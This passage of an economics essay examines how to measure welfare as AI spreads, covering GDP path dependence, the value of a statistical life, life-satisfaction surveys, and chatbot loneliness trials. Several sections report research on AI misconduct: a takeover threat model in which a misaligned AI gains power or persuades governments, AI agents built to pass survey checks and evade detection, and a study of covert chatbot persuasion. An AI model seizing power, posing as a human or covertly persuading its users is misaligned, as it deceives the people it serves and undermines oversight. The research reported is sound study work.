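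The translators' clients now pay less, however, and may gain more than the translators lose. The handloom weavers' losses likewise came with cheaper cloth for other people. TikTok is different, because most users would have been happier if everyone had stopped using it. The surplus figure is wrong about the translators and leaves out their clients unless they use chatbots themselves. A later section covers whether AI has raised productivity overall.

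Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, describe another way sensible individual choices could make everyone worse off. In their mathematical model, each person gains by using AI, but AI's quality declines as more people rely on it, and habits formed on trivial tasks spread to important ones. They conclude that welfare falls for the most important kinds of task. This result depends on how quickly AI degrades, and the model provides no evidence of that rate.

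### Dependence

Like other measures based on what people want, willingness to accept counts a craving as a benefit. Addiction researchers ask almost the same question as the chatbot surveys to measure a drug's hold on someone. They offer a choice between the drug and increasing amounts of money, and record how much it takes for the person to choose the money. Brynjolfsson's preliminary survey found that cigarettes had one of the lowest median valuations but a high mean, because smokers valued them so much. AI valuations are skewed in the same way, but so would be valuations of any product that a few people find extremely useful.

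Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, applied the addiction researchers' method to chatbots with 420 university students in Bogotá. Dependence was low, at 64 out of 160, and did not correlate with how much money students wanted for going without AI. On average, they wanted the equivalent of about $0.84 to go without it for a week but only $0.40 for four weeks, which suggests that many did not take the hypothetical choices seriously.

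Evidence of what people do with chatbots is also ambiguous. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from American homes between 2021 and 2024 and found that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing and left time on productive tasks unchanged. If AI let people get more done in the same time and have more leisure, that is a gain, but a smaller one if the extra leisure goes to platforms that many of their users wish did not exist.

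Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a full welfare analysis and that it leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise. In their wider GDP-B project, they list the hidden downsides of free products and cite an estimate that poor self-control causes 31% of social media use. They have not subtracted any of these downsides from the $172 billion.

Companies could also raise the figure without improving their products. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who do not use its product, as TikTok does by hiding comments from people without accounts. Similarly, an AI company judged on consumer surplus could make its chatbot harder to leave, for example by not letting users move their saved conversations to a competitor. Users would then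 need to be paid more to quit, and the measure would count the increase as a benefit.

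## Real GDP and the value of a statistical life

There is a good case for real GDP, the figure that GDP-B adds to. People in countries with higher GDP per person mostly live longer, and a welfare index by Jones and Peter Klenow (described in a later section) is closely correlated with GDP per person. Almost anyone who had to move to a country picked at random would hope for a rich one. Within one country, people are usually better off in the year, decade or century with higher real GDP. The Cato Institute's *GDP Is Good, Actually* makes the popular defence that GDP is imperfect but still a good baseline for judging living standards.

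Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch AI, accepts these correlations in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). But he points out that they all compare places and times that have existed, while anyone judging AI has to compare possible futures. He thinks that, of two possible futures for 2046, we should often hope for the one in which GDP has grown more slowly.

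### When real GDP tracks welfare

To measure real growth, statisticians average the growth of every good, weighting each one by its share of spending. For consumption, the formula is

*g* = Σ σᵢ*gᵢ*

where *gᵢ* is the growth in the quantity of good *i* and σᵢ is its share of spending. If people spend 20% of their money on a good and consume 1% more of it, real consumption rises by 0.2%. Leaving aside government spending and trade, real GDP is what real consumption would be if nobody saved.

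This average tracks welfare if everyone has the same preferences and those preferences are homothetic, which means that budget shares do not change with income. Someone with ten times the money then buys ten times as much of everything. Economists can describe such preferences with a function *U* that doubles whenever every quantity doubles. Shoppers buy each good until its price matches what one more unit is worth to them, so good *i*'s share of spending equals *Uᵢxᵢ*/*U*, where *xᵢ* is the quantity and *Uᵢ* the gain from one more unit. Substituting this into the formula gives

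Σ σᵢ*gᵢ* = Σ *Uᵢxᵢgᵢ* / *U* = growth of *U*

Real growth then equals the growth of *U*. Because *U* depends only on what people consume now, the order in which goods became plentiful does not matter.

Actual preferences are not homothetic, so people's budget shares shift as they get richer. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does. The weights in the average shift with these budget shares, so total measured growth depends on which goods arrived first, which economists call path dependence. Specialists in index numbers have understood this since the 1970s, but most other economists ignore it.

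### Food and string quartets

Suppose an economy produces only food, and produces 5% more of it every year, so real GDP grows by 5% a year. There is a limit to how much welfare anyone can get from food. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year.

The choice of music comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that a quartet still needs as many players and as much time to perform a piece as it ever did, while farms and factories keep producing more per worker. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to food. People who already have plenty to eat spend a growing share of their money on concerts, so the slow-growing good gets increasing weight in the average. This effect is called Baumol's cost disease.

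| Share of spending on quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

In Trammell's example the share approaches 100%, so growth falls towards 1%. Yet nobody has lost anything, since people have as much food as they would have had, and they also have music.

If growth averages 3% over the first fifty years after quartets are invented, real GDP ends up 4.4 times as high as at the start, compared with 11.5 times without quartets. If the quartets then disappear, people are left with exactly the food they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, but real GDP doesn't return to 11.5 times its starting level. It falls below 4.4 times, because statisticians record the loss of the music as negative growth.

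Trammell gives two reasons why an economy that invents more goods might grow more slowly, as in the example, even though output of many new goods, such as computer chips, grows much faster than output of old ones. First, with a fixed number of researchers, each additional good leaves fewer people improving every other one. If all the researchers could raise output of a single good by 5% a year, they could raise output of five goods by only 1% a year each. Second, new goods are expensive at first, and where producers learn by doing, they learn slowly while they are making little.

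In another of his models, every good eventually becomes free, each one later than the one before. This has already happened to the *Canterbury Tales*, which anyone online can copy without limit for free, but readers now spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, output of each good accelerates without limit, but by then people spend nothing on that good, and real GDP grows at a constant rate forever. Trammell guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady.

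In such economies, GDP and welfare still correlate across countries and over time. The country that can afford more of the existing goods is still the better place to live, and the later century still has both more goods and higher GDP, so the historical record can't rule the problem out. However, the examples show only that faster growth can go with lower welfare. Trammell doesn't estimate how often this would happen, because nobody can agree on how likely each possible future is.

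### Corrections that leave the problem in place

Economists have proposed many corrections to GDP. GDP-B adds the value of free goods, and Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura's "expanded GDP" adds work people do for themselves, such as cooking at home. Others would put prices on leisure, health or good weather. Trammell argues that if everyone had the same homothetic preferences, these corrections could in principle make real GDP a perfect measure of prosperity. Because people don't have such preferences, the corrections add items to the average, but it still depends on the path.

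Correcting the statistics can still change them a great deal. Two MIT economists used AI to read nearly a century of Sears mail-order catalogues, with millions of product listings, and estimated how much of the rise in prices reflected better goods. According to City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026), they found that American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, or about 4.2% a year, whereas existing price indexes imply 10.3-fold growth, or about 2.6% a year.

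Trammell and three colleagues estimate that American statisticians miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. Their August report, summarised on Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, estimates that this has led statisticians to understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach two points by 2028. These findings concern how accurately statisticians calculate GDP, not whether GDP tracks welfare.

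### What growth would reveal about AI

If robots could make everything, including more robots, the economy could grow as fast as the robots multiplied. Trammell notes that an octopus can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year, which suggests growth roughly one to ten million times as fast as today's. He takes this as a natural central case for a fully automated economy, but thinks the true rate could be far higher or lower. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches, historic objects or human company, permanently limits GDP growth first. Overall, he thinks growth has about a 50% chance of never exceeding ten times its present rate.

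Some of those limits would exist only in the statistics. A government could remove the limit that beaches place on GDP growth by banning beach rentals. Spending would move to faster-growing goods and GDP growth would rise sharply, but people who wanted a day by the sea would be worse off.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth speeds up very slowly before full automation, because the tasks that only people can do hold back total output even when machines do most tasks. Trammell adds that growth could stay modest even if no such tasks remained, as long as the machines kept inventing goods whose output grew slowly. A small effect on GDP would therefore be poor evidence that AI had changed little.

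Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, had already warned AI forecasters against relying on GDP, for a different reason. Several forecasters defined milestones by economic growth. Ajeya Cotra thought of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, and Paul Christiano described a slow AI "takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

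Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return is what matters, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could easily come before growth speeds up. Raising world output requires designing products, building factories and making AI cheaper than workers in many jobs, whereas taking power might require only one very capable system, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. An AI with bad aims might not need to seize power if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the people who were worried about it.

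Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not accelerate much until about 1850. He rightly warns against relying heavily on the analogy, because several other cases could be picked to suggest the opposite. Christiano was not persuaded, because he expected AI companies to develop products so quickly that the economy would speed up before the point of no return. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the post, supported Kokotajlo by pointing to the slow start of earlier technologies such as electricity.

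The timing dispute remains open, but it matters for measuring welfare whichever side is right. Like life expectancy, GDP does not fall until a disaster has happened, so the 10% growth in Jones's extinction-risk calculations would look like pure success until then.

### Putting a price on a small risk of death

Trammell doubts that any single number could replace GDP for every purpose. For living standards, he recommends a measure he devised with Jones. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) infer how good people's lives are from what they will pay to avoid dying.

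People often accept a small risk of death for money, for instance by taking a dangerous job. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that kills one more worker in 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 workers receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies. Economists call that total the value of a statistical life (VSL). American agencies use it to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost, and the US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for 2025.

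The connection to welfare takes three steps. Let *W* be the welfare a person expects from the rest of their life, and *U*′ the welfare they would get from one more dollar. A small risk ε of dying costs them ε*W*, and paying *m* dollars costs them *mU*′. If *m* is the most they would pay to remove the risk, the two are equal, so

VSL = *m*/ε = *W* / *U*′

A high VSL can therefore mean that life is good or that an extra dollar adds little utility. To separate the two, we can write *W* = VSL × *U*′, so the growth rate of *W* is the sum of the growth rates of the VSL and *U*′.

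Nobody can observe *U*′, but interest rates reveal how fast it changes. Someone who saves a dollar gives up *U*′ now and gets the dollar back next year with interest, *i*. They also care somewhat less about next year than about this one, by a rate of time preference, ρ. If they have saved the right amount, they gain nothing by saving a little more or less, which requires the value of a dollar to fall by *i* − ρ each year. With interest at 5% and time preference at 1%, a dollar must be worth about 4% less to them next year. So

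growth of *W* = growth of VSL + ρ − *i*

This measure needs no deflator because inflation raises the VSL and the interest rate by equal amounts and cancels out. That is an advantage over every money measure described so far. It also needs no list of goods, because anything that makes life better, such as an invention, a cleaner river or a fall in crime, raises *W* and therefore what people will pay to stay alive.

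The formula holds only if people plan their saving well, can save or borrow at the interest rate in the formula, and are right on average about the future. It also assumes that savers can buy fair annuities, which pay survivors a higher return at the expense of those who die. Without annuities, the death rate must be added to the right-hand side, which raises growth in *W* by about one percentage point a year.

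### American lives since 1940

Trammell and Jones applied the formula to the United States. For 1940 to 1980 they used VSLs that Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn had estimated from census data on pay in more and less dangerous work, and they joined these to the official figure for 2024. They set time preference at 1%. For the interest rate, they added one percentage point to the yield on Treasury bills (short-term government debt), because investors accept a low yield on bills for their convenience.

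| Period | VSL growth | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6% | 1.5% | 10.1% |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4% | 4.9% | −0.5% |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

At 2.3% a year, lifetime welfare grew about sevenfold from 1940 to 2024. Assuming instead that the VSL rises in line with income gives an increase of just over fivefold. The usual method gives only about a doubling because it uses a fixed formula in which each extra dollar of consumption adds less welfare than the last, so even very fast growth adds little.

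They attribute the gap to new goods. Nathan Rothschild, then the richest person in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More of the goods he could already buy would not have saved him. A fixed formula cannot account for inventions that raise the maximum welfare money can buy.

In the table, all of the gain in lifetime welfare came before 1980. Welfare stood at 8.7 times its 1940 level in 1980 and fell by a fifth, to 6.9 times, by 2024, although those decades brought longer lives and the internet. The drop is more likely to come from joining the two VSL series than from life becoming so much worse. Costa and Kahn's estimates cover men aged 18 to 30, while the official 2024 figure covers everyone and comes from different studies. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell worried that extending the series with government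 figures might teach little for this reason.

The interest rate is a bigger difficulty. An error of one percentage point changes annual welfare growth by one point, which compounds to a factor of about 2.3 over 84 years. The next table uses the version in which the VSL rises with income.

| Interest rate | Welfare in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| One point higher (their main case) | 5.1 |
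| Two points higher | 2.2 |
| Three points higher | 1.0 |
| Four points higher | 0.4 |

The highest rate implies that Americans' lifetime welfare has fallen by more than half since 1940, as Trammell and Jones point out. Few people would believe that, but a rate four points above Treasury bills isn't absurd, since shares have returned more than that on average, although part of their return compensates for risk. As of March, Trammell and Jones had not settled how to treat risk, and some treatments made measured welfare growth negative.

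The income assumption matters almost as much. If a 10% rise in income raises the VSL by only about 7%, the fivefold gain shrinks to 1.3-fold, and if it raises the VSL by about 13%, the gain becomes 21-fold. These calculations seem to use incomes that aren't adjusted for inflation, which exaggerates the spread. The newsletter article *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* (Faster, Please!) quotes the two economists calling their calculation "just suggestive".

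The finding for the decades before 1980 is more robust. Even when Trammell assumed an interest rate of about 7% a year and no time preference, Costa and Kahn's figures implied a 61% rise in welfare between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% from an optimistic calculation based on consumption.

### Other reasons the VSL might rise

Trammell lists several ways the VSL could have risen without life improving by the same amount. He treats his result as a little evidence for each of them, as well as for rapid growth in welfare.

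*W* is the difference in value between living and dying, so it also rises if death comes to seem worse. People who stopped believing in heaven, or who came to care more about staying alive for their families, would pay more for safety even if they enjoyed life no more. Religious belief has declined in the United States since 1940, so this could explain part of the rise in *W*, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much.

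People may also misjudge risks. If miners once thought coal mining safer than it was and later learned the truth, they would demand more pay, and economists would record a higher VSL. Another weakness of estimates from wages is that people who take dangerous jobs are often those who mind danger least. VSL estimates vary widely across studies. *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* (Payson, Dwyer and Payson, 2026) argues that taking the median of such results creates an illusion of scientific consensus.

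The VSL also depends on expectations, because *W* covers the years people think they have left. A widespread belief that AI would soon cure cancer could raise the VSL before AI had cured anyone. If people became convinced that AI would kill them within a decade, they would have less to lose by dying now, and their VSL would fall. Unlike life expectancy, the VSL can therefore reflect a danger in advance, but only if people believe in the danger.

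Trammell and Jones suggest that benefits of AI missing from GDP may show up as increases in the value of a statistical life (VSL). The official American figure would not capture them, because the US Department of Transportation adjusts it only for prices and real incomes. Using this method, which it adopted in 2013, the department has raised the figure from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million. If a chatbot made people's lives much better without raising their incomes, the official VSL would not change. To detect such benefits, researchers would have to estimate the VSL afresh from wages every few years, using the same method each time, and measure its growth to well within a percentage point a year. Even then, they could not tell how much of a rise came from AI, because the VSL responds to everything that makes life better or worse.

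### Whose risks count, and who sets the price

A VSL based on wages leaves out most people. Children and pensioners have no wages to study, and Costa and Kahn also excluded men with no high school education. If AI improved life mainly for old people, through better medicine, the wages of young men in dangerous jobs might hardly reflect it.

Agencies then have to decide what the missing lives are worth. In 2024 the American consumer safety regulator valued a child's life at up to about $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. It withdrew that rule from February 24, 2026, and went back to one figure for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Neither decision changed how much anyone valued a child's safety. Valuing lives in poor countries is harder, because VSLs depend on income, as did the payments people wanted for giving up Facebook. Adding VSLs up across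 the world would count a gain to Americans far more heavily than the same gain to Malawians.

Faking the raw data would be fairly difficult, because interest rates come from financial markets and wages from millions of employers. Deaths at work would be easier to misreport. If firms hid half of them, the extra $1,000 in the earlier example would appear to compensate for a risk of one in 20,000, and the VSL would double to $20 million. That would distort the trend only if firms began hiding a larger share of deaths than before. Gaming the calculation itself would be much easier. An AI company that wanted to report a large rise in welfare could use the Treasury bill rate, while a critic could add three or four points to it, and each could defend the choice.

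Governments also have a motive to change or drop the official figure, because it determines which regulations look worthwhile. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone in its air pollution rules. The agency argued that its earlier practice had given the public "false precision and confidence" (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). Payson and colleagues' criticism gives that argument some support. But *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reports that the agency will now consider only the costs to industry. Leaving the value of the lives saved out of a cost-benefit comparison has the same effect as setting it to zero.

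## Reported life satisfaction

Trammell and Jones infer how good people's lives are from the risks they take for money, whereas survey researchers ask people directly. According to Deseret News (2026), the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 people in each of 136 countries every year to rate their lives from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). Researchers call this question the Cantril ladder, after the psychologist who devised it. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which began in 1981, ask people how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, from 1 to 10.

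Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives lets researchers avoid choosing between accounts of welfare, because each person decides how much health, pleasure or success counts. The answers are also informative. *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth* (Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers, 2010) cites studies linking them to how much people smile, how well they sleep and how happy their friends think they are. In a 2022 analysis of about 700,000 answers from Germany, Britain and Australia, Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found that people who gave lower numbers were more likely to go on to leave their job, partner or neighbourhood, or to go to hospital. Those numbers predicted these outcomes better than a combined set of economic and social facts about each person.

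### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that, at any one time, richer people say they are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as they grew richer. His main explanation was that people judge their income against other people's, so a raise makes someone happier if they alone get it, but not if everyone does. If he was right, AI could make a whole country much richer without making its people more satisfied.

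Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, replied that happiness does rise with economic growth. With Daniel Sacks, they then supported this with several surveys that together covered 140 countries. Satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, so a 20% raise went with the same gain in satisfaction for someone on $500 a year as for someone on $50,000, and the relationship was no weaker among the rich. Multiplying income by about 2.7 went with a rise of 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers are spread, and on these scales it is usually around two points. The relationship was about as strong between countries as it was within countries over time, although the estimates over time were less precise.

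In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin answered that his critics had confused booms and recessions with long-run trends. Satisfaction falls in a recession and rises again in the recovery, so a short series that covers a recovery shows income and satisfaction rising together. This problem is worst for Eastern European countries whose surveys began after their economies had collapsed in the 1990s. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) left those countries out and estimated a long-run trend for each of the others. Satisfaction did not rise significantly more in countries with faster growth, either among the 54 with data from the World and European Values Surveys or among the 96 with Gallup data.

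They express the effect's size as the number of years one extra percentage point of annual growth would take to raise satisfaction by one point. The last column below shows how many times richer the country would be by then. The row for Sacks and colleagues converts their estimates the same way, assuming a standard deviation of two points.

| Estimate | Years to gain one point | Times richer by then |
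|---|---|---|
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Values Surveys | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, Gallup | 500 | 145 |
| Sacks and colleagues | 180–230 | 6–10 |
| Easterlin and O'Connor, their largest estimate | 100 | 2.7 |

Easterlin and O'Connor cite the 100-year figure to argue that even their largest estimate is small. But a one-point gain from becoming 2.7 times richer is about twice the effect that Sacks and colleagues found. The paradox therefore depends on the estimates in the first two rows, and the Gallup estimate is sensitive to the length of the series. When Easterlin and O'Connor included series as short as 10 years, instead of requiring at least 12, the relation between growth and satisfaction became significant. They attribute this to short-run fluctuations, which is plausible, but 12 years isn't much longer than 10.

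Ten years of the 20% annual growth that Amodei hopes for would multiply income by about six. Using the same conversions, Sacks and colleagues' estimates imply a gain in life satisfaction of 0.8 to 1.0 points, and Easterlin and O'Connor's first two estimates imply 0.2 to 0.4. No country in either dataset grew that fast for that long, so these figures are only a rough guide.

O'Connor (2026) stresses in *The Easterlin Paradox* that satisfaction can rise for long periods. The dispute is about whether growth causes the rise. Between 1990 and the 2010s, satisfaction stagnated in India despite rapid growth, and it rose only modestly in Brazil while GDP per person more than doubled. In China it fell and then recovered, and Easterlin blamed the fall on unemployment and cuts to the welfare state. The fall began in the decade when, by Sullivan and colleagues' figures, the price of necessities in China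 rose sharply. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier. On his view, an AI boom that put many people out of work could raise GDP and lower satisfaction.

### Unequal steps between answers

An average treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, and nobody knows whether it is. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed that this assumption can decide which of two groups comes out happier. In this invented example, people choose between "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy":

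| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average if scored 1, 2, 3 | Average if scored 1, 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Group B | 55% | 0% | 45% | 1.90 | 2.35 |

Group A can average happier than group B under the usual scoring of survey answers, but less happy on the same answers if the gap between "very happy" and "pretty happy" is larger than that scoring assumes.

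The same thing happens with longer scales whenever one group's answers are more spread out. Suppose happiness *H* follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Replacing *H* with e^(*cH*) keeps everyone in the same order but makes each step up worth more than the one below. The new mean is e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2), so if group B has the lower mean and the wider spread, it overtakes group A when

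*c* > 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²)

If group A's life satisfaction averages 6.5 with a standard deviation of 1.8, and group B's averages 6.3 with a standard deviation of 2.2, B ranks above A once each step on the scale is worth over 28% more than the one below. If the standard deviations are instead 1.9 and 2.0, each step would have to be worth 2.8 times the one below to reverse the ranking, which is hard to believe.

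Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research, including the Easterlin paradox, by transforming the response scale in ways they considered plausible. The best reply so far is Kaiser and Oswald's study, which found that the chance of leaving a job or a partner falls in a nearly straight line as reported satisfaction rises. One would expect this if the steps on the scale were about equal, but it does not prove that they are, because the chance of leaving might itself respond unevenly to how people feel.

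*Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) avoids the problem by comparing medians. Stretching the scale doesn't change who is in the middle, so in the example above the middle person in group B is always "not too happy". But if AI made the most miserable tenth of a country much happier, the median would not show it.

### When a 10 changes its meaning

People may also change what they mean by 10 as life improves, which researchers call rescaling. Suppose a woman's life scores 30 on a fixed scale that nobody can see, and the best life she can imagine scores 50. She rates her life a 6 out of 10. Thirty years later her life scores 60, but she has seen how much better a life can be, and the best she can imagine now scores 100. She still answers 6, so her survey answers don't show that her score on the fixed scale has doubled.

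Rescaling is easy to confuse with adaptation because both leave survey answers unchanged. Someone who has adapted to a bigger house is no more satisfied than before, whereas someone who has rescaled is more satisfied but gives the same number. A hedonist would see no gain in the first case and a large one in the second.

Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tested for rescaling in *Is it possible to raise national happiness?* (2026), using old American surveys in which people rated both their present and their past lives. If the average rating was 6.5 in both 1960 and 1965, but people in 1965 rated their lives five years earlier at 6.0, then by their 1965 standards their lives had improved by half a point. After correcting for such shifts, Prati and Senik found that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, about in step with GDP.

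That would resolve the Easterlin paradox for the United States, but it depends on memory, and people who like to think they have made progress may remember the past as worse than it was. O'Connor's evidence that average life satisfaction rises for decades in some countries shows that shifting standards do not cancel out every gain, but it does not show how much they hide.

AI could make rescaling worse. Someone who hears that 150 healthy years may soon be possible might rate her life lower, even though it hasn't changed, because the best possible life has improved. The ladder question is especially vulnerable to this because it defines 10 as the best possible life. O'Connor also cites evidence that the question's wording makes people think about power and wealth, which could strengthen the link between their answers and GDP.

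### The latest surveys

The *World Happiness Report* (2026) uses Gallup's ladder. Its executive summary (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) finds that young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the average score for people under 25 has fallen by 0.86 points in 20 years (Gallup, 2026). Happiness is still rising worldwide.

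Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch blame social media for harm to adolescents large enough to show up in whole populations. But Helliwell and colleagues point out that in other parts of the world, where social media is just as common, young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults'. Researchers still disagree about social media after 15 years of data, so they are unlikely to settle AI's effect quickly by watching national averages.

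Sampling error would make a gain of 0.1 points from AI hard to detect. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of two points, a country's average for one year has a margin of error of about 0.12 points, or more if the sample is clustered.

The Global Flourishing Study, which researchers at Harvard and Baylor run with Gallup, has recruited more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and aims to question the same people every year for five years. The questions cover happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. In the first results, published in 2025, Indonesia scored highest and Japan lowest. Richer countries often scored well on financial security and life evaluation but worse on meaning. Average flourishing was roughly flat from 18 to about 50 and then rose with age. Researchers could compare how answers change among people who take up AI and similar people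 who don't, though the two groups would differ in other ways too.

### Survey answers from AI agents

Researchers increasingly collect survey answers online, where they can't see who is answering. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered surveys as a person with a consistent age, education and history. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. He calculated that between 10 and 52 AI-generated answers, at about five cents each, could have flipped the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. He concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response is a human one (abstract reprinted in DC Sociological Society, *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

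Those polls were nearly tied, and a small number of fake answers can shift an average. If a survey of 1,000 people gives an average of 6.5, adding 30 fake answers of 10 raises it to 6.6.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood showed only that an agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link. On a commercial panel, an agent would also need an account with a believable history and would have to pass checks on its device and its pattern of answers. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific, and another used to advise it. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their letter.

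Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence on how common AI agents that answer online surveys are, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person, then kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. One checked for unnatural typing, and others hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. When they ran the survey on seven platforms, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person.

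That is reassuring about the chatbot valuations in an earlier section, which came from Prolific, but less so about deliberate manipulation. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew the tests build an agent to beat them, and the tests never detected it. They note that the agent cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so nobody would run it for the pay. But someone who wanted to change the result would not need to make a profit, and could buy 1,000 answers for about $6,000.

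Interviewing people face to face would remove most of this risk. So would drawing names from a population register, which Nordic statistical offices can do. If an official invites a particular person and checks their identity, an AI agent can't use a thousand accounts to answer the survey. Linking the answers to tax and health records would also expose implausible ones. Gallup does most of its world polling in person or by telephone, so its ladder scores are safer than those from online surveys.

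Sampling from a population register helps ensure that respondents are real people, but they can still ask a chatbot to fill in the form. Switching from web forms to interviews can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, because people tend to rate their lives more highly when speaking to an interviewer. Neither method helps if AI has changed what people sincerely say.

### Whether chatbots could talk people into an answer

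Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how far a chatbot can shift opinions without its users noticing. They built an assistant and recruited 3,160 American registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant was instructed to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject. A third group used the ordinary assistant throughout.

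| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (margin −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (margin 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert version had few chances to work. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen a mention of basic income, and that share reached only 60% even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. They measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may fade. In a side experiment, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and about 60% of the shift in opinion remained three weeks later.

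This is reassuring about elections, but only partly so about life satisfaction. People rarely raise basic income with a chatbot, but they talk about their work, health and families all the time, so a company that wanted its users to feel better about their lives would have far more chances to influence them. But people also know much more about their own lives than about basic income, and should be harder to persuade. If covert persuasion had the same effect on the ladder, it would add about 0.07 points, less than the sampling error in a national survey.

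### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Randomised trials show more clearly than national averages how chatbots affect people's feelings. They also limit the rescaling problem, because both groups experience the same changes in what counts as a good life.

In the largest trial, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365. The people who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so judging a chatbot by how much users like talking to it can be misleading.

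In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 306 ChatGPT users for two weeks and for 319 others for one day. Most of these people used AI mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal matters. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which is like moving a person from the 50th to the 46th percentile of loneliness. The two-week group also met more people in person and worked no fewer hours. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

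The two-week break from AI had no significant effect on mood or on broader psychological well-being. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 of the 625 participants answered that survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, so some may have reported what they expected to feel. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample excludes the people who value chatbots most.

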